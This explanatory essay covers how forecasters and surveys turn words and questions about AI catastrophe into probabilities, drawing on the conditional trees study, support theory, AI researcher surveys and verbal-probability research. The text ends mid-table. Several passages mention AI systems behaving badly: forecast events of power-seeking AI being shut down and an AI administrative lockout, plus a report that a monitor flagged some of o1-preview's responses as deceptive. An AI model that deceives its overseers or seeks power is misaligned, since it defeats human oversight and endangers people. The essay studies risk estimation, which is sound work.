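The researchers couldn't ask people to consider all 75 questions carefully, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a smaller set for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. The same eight superforecasters took part, along with eleven experts. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. Each expert answered a random selection of the questions, so only four to six experts judged any one question.

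For comparison, the researchers took ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Some of the results, as average percentages of the maximum value, were:

| Event | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative lockout by 2030 | interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
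| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No aligned general AI exists by 2070 | interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a particular Turing test before 2030 | website | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Human–machine intelligence parity before 2040 | website | 0.14% | 4.19% |

According to the superforecasters, nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten from the websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among those with answers due from 2050 to 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

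One person's answer can dominate these averages. The superforecaster in the worked example scored the lockout question at 25%, and without that person the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an unusual opinion in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger one. The overall advantage doesn't depend on this question alone, since the other interview questions for 2030 still average about seven times the score of the website questions.

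A more serious problem is that the researchers selected the two sets differently. They chose nine of the 13 interview questions because they had scored well in an earlier round, but chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. Two other interview questions, picked at random from the bottom half of the earlier ratings, averaged 0.14%, about the same as the website questions. Two questions are too few to be sure, but much of the interview questions' advantage may come from picking the high-scoring ones afterwards, which anyone could also do with questions from a website.

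The sorting was unreliable. The researchers asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to predict which questions the experts would find informative. For the 2030 questions, the colleagues' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own. One of the questions picked at random from the bottom half, about AI systems buying goods by themselves, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. The question about a million deaths, which ranked first among the superforecasters, was eliminated in the quick round and returned only in a later survey.

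The p-value is also based only on superforecasters' scores. For the experts, a website question about intelligence parity was the third most informative of the 13 they judged. The researchers concede that the websites don't try to find informative questions, so it would be surprising if a deliberate attempt did no better.

All these scores depend on what people predict about their own future beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that forecasts over decades are accurate, or that people can make accurate conditional forecasts at all. A question may have a high value of information because someone has misjudged how strongly two events are connected.

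### One question, two meanings

The experts considered "No aligned AGI" the most informative question. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimate of extinction risk by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth.

The question counts as true if no system is both highly capable and aligned, either because all the capable systems are misaligned or because there are no capable systems. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters were thinking of a world without AGI, which would be much safer. A modeller could separate the two cases by asking first whether AGI exists and then, if it does, whether any of it is aligned.

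Warning signs cause a similar difficulty. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study, a reader asked why the experts thought extinction was more likely after the administrative lockout, since a frightening incident might make governments take AI more seriously and so reduce the risk. The reply was that very few experts had judged the question, and that they may have expected this kind of incident to provoke a weak response. In another of the institute's projects, a largely overlapping group said that incidents with many deaths or great damage would lower their estimate, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

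To see how events jointly affect the risk, the researchers also asked the superforecasters about every combination of four events, which gives a full conditional probability table with 2⁴ = 16 rows. Seven people completed it. The average risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

### What has happened to the events since

Most of the events have deadlines in 2030 or later, so the trees as a whole can't be tested yet. One event may already have happened, depending on how strictly we read the question. An expert had suggested that a deployed AI system might do something bad or deceptive, and that an investigation would find it wasn't a mistake. The writers gave this event three alternative conditions, and the last requires only that a leading developer publicly report "deceptive" behaviour, or something equivalent, by one of its own advanced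 systems.

In September 2024, a month after the study appeared, OpenAI's system card for its o1-preview model reported that a monitor had flagged about 0.8% of the model's responses as deceptive. This falls far short of what the expert described, but it arguably meets the question's last condition. When a question joins its conditions with "or", meeting the weakest one is enough for a yes. The superforecasters had given the event a 32% chance by 2030 and said that it would, on average, roughly triple their estimate of the risk of extinction. It is hard to imagine many of them tripling their estimate because of that report.

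The question about power-seeking has the same weakness. For the answer to be yes, developers must try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million after it has shown one of seven behaviours. One of these is hacking, with no minimum for the damage, so switching off a model that had hacked something trivial could count.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions based on the study, asked the public to forecast four of the events and their effect on the risk of extinction. Few people seem to have answered such questions. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* had a forecast of 70% from twelve people. Manifold's question with the same title stood at 66% in May 2025. The study's superforecasters had said 38% and its experts 54%. For the administrative lockout, Manifold's *Before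 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 34% in December 2025, compared with 16% from the study's superforecasters and 37% from its experts.

Manifold's market on extinction conditional on these events gave the following probabilities in May 2026:

| Event | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of a power-seeking AI | 45% | 13% |
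| Administrative lockout | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 13% | 5% |

These numbers are practically incoherent. The first row implies an overall risk between 13% and 45%, and the last row implies one between 5% and 13%. Both can be true only if the risk is exactly 13%, which would require a shutdown to be impossible and the growth in revenue to be certain. Hardly anyone had traded in this market, so nobody had much reason to correct the prices. Publishing informative questions therefore doesn't guarantee useful answers.

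### Splitting an event into alternative causes

The choice of questions can change the answers even when the event stays the same. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting, fuel and ignition systems, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems".

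People who saw the full tree of car problems gave its last branch, "all other problems", an average probability of 0.078. Others saw a tree without the branches for starting, ignition and vandalism. They should have moved the probability of these causes to "all other problems", raising it to 0.468, but they gave it only 0.140. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake, giving the missing causes and the remainder a combined probability of about 0.22 instead of 0.44. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but they gave too little weight to causes that the tree left out.

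Conversely, when the researchers split one branch into two, people thought it accounted for more of the failures.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed an explanation in *Support Theory*. They argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

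P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is split into separate parts, A₁ and A₂, the parts together can have more support than the whole:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming one part of a category reminds people of it and makes it seem more important. In one of the experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Their average answer was 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, while the separate estimates added up to 53%.

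About 92% of deaths were natural, so splitting the natural causes made the estimate more accurate, while splitting the unnatural ones made it less accurate. Splitting a category raises its estimate whether that estimate was too low or too high.

A catastrophe model that lists misuse, accidents, war and loss of control will probably produce a higher total risk than a single question about catastrophe. Although this doesn't show which answer is better, it does mean that a modeller shouldn't split only one side of a question into parts. If the questionnaire lists six ways for a safeguard to fail, it should also list the ways people might notice and repair the failure.

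Something like this may have happened in the conditional trees study. Two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% and the other from 1%, between the main survey and the exercise with sixteen combinations. Nobody else's estimate changed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the effort of thinking through the scenarios may have been responsible. The two changes raised the average to 0.94%, almost four times the earlier figure, which is a larger effect than most of the individual events in the survey would have had.

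### Splitting an event into successive steps

A chain of steps can have the opposite effect, because every uncertain step lowers the product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the resulting mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which produced an overall chance of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

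One success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method can lead people to set the later probabilities too low. A candidate who survives five stages has shown unusual strength, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be higher than it seemed at the start. If the six conditional probabilities were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, their product would be about 14%, more than nine times the result of using 0.5 throughout. People may struggle to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened, and may be reluctant to say 0.95 about anything.

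Critics can raise the same worry about Carlsmith's six premises. People who hear about only one route to an outcome may also forget the others, as the mechanics did.

The usual reply is that a direct estimate rests on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. Someone who says "5%" without listing any steps may have forgotten that developers must deploy the system before it can cause harm, or may assume that nobody could switch it off. Splitting the estimate lets other people find the step they disagree with. A low product is also correct if several steps are uncertain and largely independent.

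The worry is therefore mainly about how people answer the questions, and a modeller can test for it. One group could estimate the probability of the whole chain directly, another could answer step by step, and a third could answer with some steps merged. If the overall probability falls whenever the modeller adds a step, people probably aren't fully conditioning each answer on the earlier steps.

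The modeller must also keep each person's answers together, as Bates's survey showed. Beard and colleagues warn that the typical answers to the parts may not match the typical answer to the whole. Suppose one person gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a second gives 0.1 and 0.9, and a third gives 0.5 and 0.5. The median for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the medians gives 0.25. But the products for the three people are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, with a median of 0.09. Multiplying the medians therefore makes the risk look nearly three times as high, even though each person's answers are coherent.

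### Percentages or odds

The form of the answer can matter even more than how the question splits an event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds of one in X after seeing example odds for some rare events.

Five per cent is 1 in 20, so the first answer is 750,000 times the second. That gap is far larger than any plausible disagreement about what "unlikely" means. The test changed both the odds and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

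Both formats probably influence people's answers. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because these look like small percentages, and few people think of writing 0.0001%. The odds format makes tiny probabilities easy to express, but it also encourages people to choose an impressively large number. People often say "one in a million" to mean that something won't happen, and they may not distinguish it from one in a hundred thousand.

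The size of the gap suggests that many people have no stable number in mind for a very rare event. The answer of 1 in 15 million looks more precise, but that is no reason to prefer it. A modeller could ask for the probability in both formats and show people their two answers together. Someone who has written "5%" and "1 in a million" can then explain which is closer to what they meant. The modeller would also need to choose the examples carefully, because a list with only lightning strikes and lottery wins suggests a much lower answer than one that includes house fires and car accidents.

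### The extinction question in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked AI researchers about extinction in several ways. In its survey from autumn 2023, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, different respondents saw different versions of the question. All three versions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

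| Cause and time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

The last event in the table can't be more likely than the first because it is a special case of it: if people can't control an advanced AI system and it wipes them out, an advance in AI has caused human extinction. Yet the median estimate for the last event was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual respondent was necessarily incoherent, but the two groups' answers are inconsistent with each other. A natural explanation from support theory is that the longer question brings more evidence to mind because it describes a way for the disaster to happen.

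The time limit made little difference. The respondents may have thought nearly all of the risk falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. A modeller who wants the risk for the next ten years can't work it out from these answers.

AI Impacts also used an older question, in which respondents assume that AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In the 2023 survey, the worst outcome had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. These probabilities are conditional on the assumption about AI, so they shouldn't go in the same place in a model as the answers in the table. The worst outcome could also include disasters that leave most people alive and in control.

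The choice between the median and the mean matters at least as much as the wording. For the first version of the question, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Newspaper reports that "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of extinction" leave out the question's wording, the other outcome it covered and most of the disagreement among respondents.

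These surveys also can't supply a probability for the final node of the conditional trees, which is the population falling below 5,000. Permanent disempowerment could leave billions of people alive, so someone could coherently answer 10% to the survey question and 0.1% to the question at the final node.

### Writing the questions automatically

The conditional trees study required more than twenty interviews, a team of question writers and several surveys. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do part of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which language models search the web, write forecasting questions and later find the answers.

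Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the system's 1,499 questions were unambiguous and verifiable, a higher rate than they estimate for Metaculus. That would leave roughly 60 with a flaw. The system also correctly answered about 95% of the questions a few months later. If the two kinds of error are independent, around 91% of the questions were both sound and correctly answered.

This is good enough for testing forecasters, the system's purpose, because a few bad questions make little difference to an average over hundreds. It is less reassuring for a catastrophe model, in which one flawed question can distort the whole product. The developers could also check the system's questions because the answers were known within months. Nobody can do this with questions about an event in 2070, and such questions are more likely to depend on hard-to-define terms like "aligned".

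A clear question may still be useless. Two of the website questions in the conditional trees study, about AI-made films and about language models playing chess, had definite answers but scored 0.00% for the superforecasters. A generator for catastrophe models would have to estimate the value of information as well as check the wording. A language model could make a first estimate with little effort by standing in for the experts, but when the researchers' colleagues tried this, the model's ratings of the 2030 questions were nearly the reverse of the experts'. Before discarding any questions, a modeller should therefore ask the experts to rate a random sample and compare their ratings with the language model's.

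## Surveys: what numbers people give to the words

The calculation for the AI chain used invented ranges for "possible but unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". Researchers have been collecting real ranges since the 1960s, usually by giving people a list of phrases and asking what percentage each one stands for. A modeller can use these answers when the author of a text isn't available to explain what "likely" meant.

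### Sixty years of the same question

*Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967), one of the early surveys, asked 188 people what probability they gave to each of 41 words and phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, but the probabilities for opposite phrases didn't add up to 1. "Quite likely" came out at 0.79 and "quite unlikely" at 0.11, rather than 0.21.

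Beyth-Marom's *How probable is probable?* (1982) tested political forecasters, who use probability phrases in their work. According to Budescu and Wallsten's *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (1995), the forecasters put numbers on 14 common phrases, first in isolation and later in paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. Beyth-Marom also proposed a standard vocabulary, one of many such proposals, which sorted 19 phrases into seven ranges.

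Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average probabilities that people gave to 52 expressions in 20 studies, mainly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, though not for "possible", the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the studies had used different questions and instructions.

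Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people. They kept the 35 expressions that at least four of the studies covered. The average estimates ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". The 7% is odd, since Mosteller and Youtz put "impossible" at 1%. A few careless or unusual high answers could have raised the average, because no answer can be below zero to offset them.

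Two recent surveys reached many more people. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (*Harvard Business Review*, 2018) asked 1,700 people about a range of words. Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist, then ran an online quiz because the largest open dataset he could find covered just over a hundred people (*There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). In his dataset, *CAPphrase*, more than 5,000 people each gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases and chose the stronger phrase in a series of pairs.

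Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the figures in all but the last two columns of the table from the quiz answers of 5,174 people. The last two columns come from Ho, Budescu and colleagues' *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, in which about 30 Canadian and 25 British intelligence analysts rated how well different percentages fitted each phrase. These columns show the average of the best-fitting percentages. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied.

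| Phrase | Quiz: median | Quiz: mean | Quiz: middle 80% of answers | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely* | 90% | 85.3% (10.9) | 75–95% | 86.0% (11.3) | 82.9% (8.4) |
| Likely | 75% | 72.6% (10.3) | 60–85% | 73.3% (18.7) | 74.4% (9.8) |
| Possible* | 40% | 39.7% (18.2) | 15–60% | not asked | not asked |
| Unlikely | 20% | 19.0% (11.3) | 5–30% | 36.5% (27.8) | 28.3% (22.4) |
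| Very unlikely* | 5% | 9.2% (12.4) | 1–20% | 25.5% (26.0) | 18.2% (21.2) |

*The quiz used "highly likely", "could happen" and "highly unlikely" instead. The British analysts also saw "highly unlikely".

### Averages agree better than people do

The averages for "likely" differ by at most two percentage points, although one group was website visitors and the others were intelligence analysts. Medical surveys have found similar agreement. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, report that physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same medians for 12 expressions.

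The question's format doesn't seem to matter much either. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz had 115 students choose the best number for each phrase, mark the range of acceptable numbers, and choose the phrases that suited a given number. The three methods produced much the same results.

Agreement is worse at the bottom of the table. The averages for "unlikely" range from 19% to 36.5%, and those for "very unlikely" from 9% to 25.5%. The analysts' groups were small, and the large standard deviations suggest that a few people gave very high answers. But the disagreement isn't limited to small groups. Vogel and colleagues found that the studies' averages differed by significantly more than chance would explain for 29 of their 35 expressions. Their "consensus" is therefore mainly about the order of the phrases and their rough positions.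 Kong and colleagues likewise found that seven of their expressions had the same order as in an earlier study but different values.

These differences matter more for catastrophe models than for most uses of the data. In the quiz, the mean for "highly unlikely" is almost twice the median, so a modeller who uses the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the estimated risk. When a model multiplies probabilities, ratios matter more than differences. The middle 80% of answers for "highly unlikely" run from 1% to 20%, a twentyfold range, and for "improbable" from 1% to 30%. For "realistic possibility", which has the largest standard deviation (20.5 points) and which Thimons calls the most ambiguous phrase, they run from 25% to 80%, roughly a threefold range.

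A precise average can also hide how much people disagree. With more than 5,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the mean of "likely" is only about 72.3% to 72.9%. This interval measures uncertainty about the average, so a modeller who used it as the range of meanings would be far too confident. The middle 90% of answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 90% in the Mauboussins' survey and from 50% to 95% in the survey by Reagan and colleagues.

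Differences in how people use percentages could explain some of this disagreement, but not all of it, because people also disagreed about the order of the phrases when researchers asked them to rank them without using numbers. Budescu and Wallsten report that people agree most about phrases near 0%, 50% and 100%, and least about those in between.

### How consistent one person is

People who translate the same phrase into a number twice give fairly similar answers. Budescu and Wallsten cite studies of army personnel, of psychology students and faculty, and of children aged 9 to 15 that all found far more variation between people than within one person. Much of the disagreement in a survey therefore reflects stable differences in how people use words.

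An author turns a degree of belief into a word, which is the reverse of what these studies asked people to do. In an experiment that tested the step from probability to word, 20 people described each of 11 probabilities six times. The probabilities appeared as spinners, discs with a coloured sector whose size shows the chance that a pointer lands on it. In about half of the comparisons, the use of a phrase varied more within one person than between people. An author who writes "likely" in two places may therefore mean two quite different probabilities, even if they would answer consistently when asked what "likely" means.

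The 20 people also came up with 111 different phrases for the 11 probabilities, so any published table will lack many of the phrases an author uses. Dhami and Wallsten found that when each person's phrases are ranked from weakest to strongest, phrases with the same rank tend to have similar meanings for different people, even when the words differ. A modeller could partly solve the problem by ranking all the likelihood phrases in a long report before translating any. This would help less with a text that has only two or three such phrases, since nobody knows which other phrases the author would have used.

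*How likely is 'likely'?* (2026) provides another test of consistency by comparing people's choices between pairs of phrases in Kucharski's quiz with the numbers they gave. The language model Claude wrote this analysis without human guidance, so its results deserve some caution. A person's choice of the stronger phrase agreed with their own numbers 99% of the time when those numbers were more than 40 points apart, and 73% of the time when they were less than five points apart. People chose "likely" over "probable" in only 53% of direct comparisons, which fits the finding by Reagan and colleagues that the two words mean practically the same.

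### Why "possible" splits people into two groups

Mosteller and Youtz found that "possible" meant distinctly different things to different people. It can mean only that an event isn't impossible, so a chance of one in a million is enough. It can also be an estimate, somewhere below "likely" but high enough to take seriously. Someone using the first sense may answer 5%, and someone using the second may answer 50%.

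The average is a poor summary of such answers. If half the respondents said 5% and the other half said 55%, the average would be 30%, which nobody chose. A modeller would do better to calculate the result twice, once for each meaning, and see whether the difference matters.

The word is also vague for each person. Budescu and Wallsten describe an experiment in which people gave the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could stand for. The typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". Someone who accepts anything from 10% to 70% for a phrase has to pick one number in a survey that requires one, and part of the spread in the answers may come from these arbitrary choices.

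Adding an adjective to "possibility" doesn't remove the disagreement. The middle 90% of answers to the Mauboussins' survey for "real possibility" ran from 20% to 80%, the same range that Kent heard from his colleagues for "serious possibility". *How likely is 'likely'?* reports that most people in the quiz put "realistic possibility" near 60%, but a sizeable minority put it below 30%. It suggests that the minority read the phrase as "only a realistic possibility".

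### Why "likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to 100

If "unlikely" were the exact opposite of "likely", their values would add up to 100%. In Kucharski's quiz, the means add up to 91.6%, so "likely" is closer to 50% than "unlikely" is. Reagan and colleagues found the same pattern for most pairs of positive and negative phrases, but not for phrases with the word "chance". The averages for the two groups of analysts add up to slightly more than 100%, but they include the unusually high answers for "unlikely".

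This is probably because people start to say "likely" not far above an even chance but save "unlikely" for events that would surprise them. Many people would call a 60% chance of rain "likely", but fewer would call a 40% chance of a dry day "unlikely". The quiz answers fit this explanation. About a tenth of people put "likely" at 60% or below, whereas nine in ten put "unlikely" at 30% or below.

Mosteller and Youtz offer a simple rule for modified phrases. "Very" halves a word's distance to the nearer end of the scale, so a word at 70% moves to 85%. Negation also halves the distance, but places the word at the opposite end. In the 1967 survey, "quite likely" is 21 points below 100%, so "quite unlikely" should be about 10.5 points above 0%, and it was 11%. In the quiz, the rule gives 86% for "highly likely", close to the actual mean of 85%, but 14% for "unlikely", below the actual 19%. The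 rule is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a table, but not a substitute for asking people.

Because of this asymmetry, a modeller should translate the author's own phrase first and only then subtract from 1 to get the probability of the opposite outcome. If an author writes that people are "unlikely" to correct a misaligned AI system, the quiz means give a probability of 0.19 for success and therefore 0.81 for failure. If the modeller first rewrites the sentence as "failure is likely", the probability of failure is 0.73. For the same reason, an expert who calls failure "likely" and success "unlikely" hasn't necessarily contradicted themselves, even though the translated values add up to 0.92.

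### Three ways to turn answers into a range

**Percentiles of the answers** are the easiest to calculate. The modeller discards the lowest and highest tenth of people's answers, which leaves 5% to 30% for "unlikely" in the quiz. This range measures how much people disagree about the best number. It can be narrow even if everyone finds the phrase vague, as long as they all choose the same number.

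**Each person's bounds** measure that vagueness directly. The modeller asks each person for the lowest and highest probability the phrase could describe, then takes the medians of the low and high answers separately. In another experiment that Budescu and Wallsten cite, 65 people did this for 19 phrases, and the typical range was wider than 10 percentage points for 14 of them. The bounds don't show whether probabilities near the middle of a range fit the phrase better than those near its ends.

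**Membership functions** add this information by scoring how well a phrase fits each probability, from 0 (no fit) to 1 (perfect fit). To measure one carefully, researchers show a person two spinners with different probabilities and ask which one the phrase describes better, and by how much. They calculate the scores from many of these comparisons. People give similar judgments when they repeat the task, and the scores help predict their answers in other tasks. Asking people to rate each probability directly is quicker and gives nearly the same curves.

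The curves differ in shape as well as position. In one study, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" rose to a peak and then fell, while 25% started at their highest point and fell steadily as the probability increased. For people whose curves only fell, the best example of an unlikely event is one that almost never happens.

A membership function, written μ(p), isn't a probability distribution, and the area under it needn't be 1. A modeller who wants a single number can take its peak or its weighted average:

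average = (sum of p × μ(p)) / (sum of μ(p))

In a survey of about 340 Americans, Ho and colleagues used each person's lower bound, best estimate and upper bound for a phrase to draw a triangular curve, which scores 0 at the two bounds and 1 at the best estimate. To get ranges for the group, they averaged everyone's curves for each phrase and found the points where the curves of neighbouring phrases crossed. Between two crossing points, one phrase fits better than any other on the list. The ranges were 0–15% for "very unlikely", 15–40% for "unlikely", 40–75% for "likely" and 75–100% for "very likely".

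These ranges depend heavily on which phrases are on the list. "Likely" extends down to 40% because the list had no phrase for an even chance. The Canadian analysts' ratings produced a range of 10–20% for "very unlikely" when the list included "remote chance", and 0–10% when it didn't. Crossing points are useful for designing a fixed scale, where writers must choose from the list, but less suitable for interpreting an author who could have used any phrase.

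### Working out "possible but unlikely"

None of these surveys reports a number for the phrase "possible but unlikely", so the modeller has to combine the answers for its parts. In the quiz, the middle 80% of answers run from 15% to 60% for "could happen" and from 5% to 30% for "unlikely". If the probability has to fit both descriptions, it lies in the overlap, 15–30%. If the modeller averages the ends of the two ranges, the combined range is 10–45%, and the average of the medians is 30%.

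Bounds and membership functions need one person's answers for both words. Imagine a reader for whom "unlikely" means 5–35%, with 20% as the best example, and "possible" means 10–70%, with 40% as the best example. The bounds overlap from 10% to 35%. With triangular curves, the score for "unlikely" falls from 1 at 20% to 0 at 35%, and the score for "possible" rises from 0 at 10% to 1 at 40%. The curves cross where the scores are equal:

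(35 − p)/15 = (p − 10)/30, so p ≈ 27

The probability that best fits both words is 27%, where each has a score of about 0.56. A higher or lower probability would fit one of the words worse. A modeller can narrow the range by requiring a minimum score for both words. A minimum of one third, for example, narrows it to 20–30%.

Averaging the reader's numbers gives a different answer, with a lower bound of 7.5%, an upper bound of 52.5% and a best example of 30%. Averaging the heights of the curves instead gives a curve that runs from 5% to 70% and peaks at 20%.

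*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes two experiments that compared people's membership functions for single phrases with their functions for combinations of phrases. The results ruled out the standard rules for "and", which require both phrases to fit, and gave some evidence that people average the phrases' meanings. No single kind of averaging worked best for everybody.

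The review applies this finding to a person who receives two separate opinions, for instance "possible" from one adviser and "unlikely" from another. To study language models, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table of 115 phrases from the older surveys, and they average the values whenever one statement contains several phrases. They cite Budescu and Wallsten's work as support, but an author who writes "possible but unlikely" is giving one opinion. "Possible" may only mean that the event can't be ruled out, in which case the estimate comes from "unlikely" alone.

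| Interpretation | Range | Single value |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible" only rules out zero (quiz) | 5–30% | 20% |
| Both words must fit (quiz) | 15–30% | about 23%, the midpoint |
| Both words must fit (imagined reader) | 10–35% | 27% |
| Average of the two words (quiz) | 10–45% | 30% |
| Average of the two words (imagined reader) | 7.5–52.5% | 30% |

If the phrase comes from one author, 5–30% with a central value near 20% seems the most sensible choice, because "but" suggests that the author is conceding a point before giving the estimate. The case for 30% is stronger if the phrase combines two separate opinions. In the AI chain, with failed correction at 0.70 and catastrophe at 0.875, raising the probability of deployment from 0.20 to 0.30 raises the total from 0.12 to 0.18. The invented 5–30% range for deployment happens to match the quiz answers for "unlikely" alone.

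A modeller who doesn't want to choose an interpretation could put the complete phrase in a small survey. If the answers varied about as much as they did for "unlikely", a hundred people would be enough to estimate the average to within about two points.

### Who answered, and what they had in mind

The people in Kucharski's quiz chose to take part. At least two thirds lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, 77% said English was their first language, and many were highly educated. Thimons suspects many of them deal with probability at work. More answers from the same kind of people would make the averages more precise but not more representative. The Mauboussins also put their survey online for anyone to take. They found women tended to give higher numbers than men, so a different mix of respondents could have changed the averages.

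A different problem with the older surveys is that about half of those Vogel and colleagues pooled were of students. None of these surveys was designed to sample people who write about AI catastrophes. If such writers use "unlikely" for a 2% risk, a table based on the public's answers would make their estimate about ten times too high.

Most of the surveys also presented phrases without an event. A respondent who sees only the word "unlikely" may be thinking of rain, a lost football match or a plane crash, and researchers can't tell which from the answer. Later experiments confirmed that the numbers people give depend on the event. Beyth-Marom's forecasters disagreed more about most phrases when they read them in real reports than when they saw them on their own.

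## Experiments on how context changes the number behind a word

*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) found that people interpreted the same probability word differently depending on how common a medical condition seemed and how serious it was. Context also had some strong effects that neither factor explained. If a doctor mentions a "slight chance" of warts to one patient and a "slight chance" of skin cancer to another, the two won't hear roughly the same probability, so a single table from words to numbers can't serve every node in a model.

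### Worse outcomes and higher numbers

Weber and Hilton asked people what number they thought their doctor meant by probability phrases about various medical conditions. At first, people gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions. This was probably an effect of the **base rate**, which is how often an event happens in general, because serious illnesses tend to be rarer. To find an effect of severity, researchers have to compare events that people consider equally common.

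When Weber and Hilton controlled for base rates, they found that people gave the same phrase a higher number when the outcome was worse. Weber (1994) gives an example in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*. Most people gave a higher number to a "slight chance" of gastric disturbances than to a "slight chance" of skin cancer, but people who thought they were equally likely to get either condition gave the higher number to skin cancer.

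Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, report that in the same research, when base rates were equal, the numbers rose with severity up to a point and then fell as the conditions became life-threatening. Skin cancer got a lower number than moderately severe conditions. This is compatible with Weber's example, since gastric disturbances are mild, but it makes extrapolating from stomach complaints to human extinction risky.

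Later results are mixed too. Harris and Corner found in 2011 that people gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a very bad outcome than when it described a more neutral one. But Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which cancer patients responded similarly to verbal descriptions of a blood transfusion's side effects, whether illness or death.

### The cost of being wrong

Weber explains the severity effect by the different consequences of underestimating and overestimating a risk. A patient who underestimates a "slight chance" of skin cancer may skip the check-ups and die, while one who overestimates it has a few unnecessary appointments. If the phrase is vague, it makes sense to lean towards the safer mistake. People might do this by starting from the word's usual value and then imagining more probabilities above it than below it.

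This explanation also predicts that people will assign higher numbers to a probability word when the outcome is very good, because someone who underestimates the chance of a good outcome may fail to pursue it. Cohen and Wallsten found such an effect with lotteries. The explanation can be tested, because the effect should reverse when overestimating is the worse mistake.

Two people reading the same sentence could enter different numbers into a catastrophe model even if they agree on what a word such as "likely" generally means. An official responsible for emergency planning may worry most about underestimating a risk, while a researcher may worry about looking alarmist.

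### The speaker's tact

People often use words like "possibly" to soften bad news they are fairly sure about. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) argue that this is why listeners hear higher probabilities for severe outcomes. They asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and saying the same about deafness. About 4% of the French population developed each condition in a year. The participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether the doctor was unsure or trying to be tactful.

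The table shows the average of the best-fitting percentages, with the number of people in brackets:

| What the doctor was doing | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
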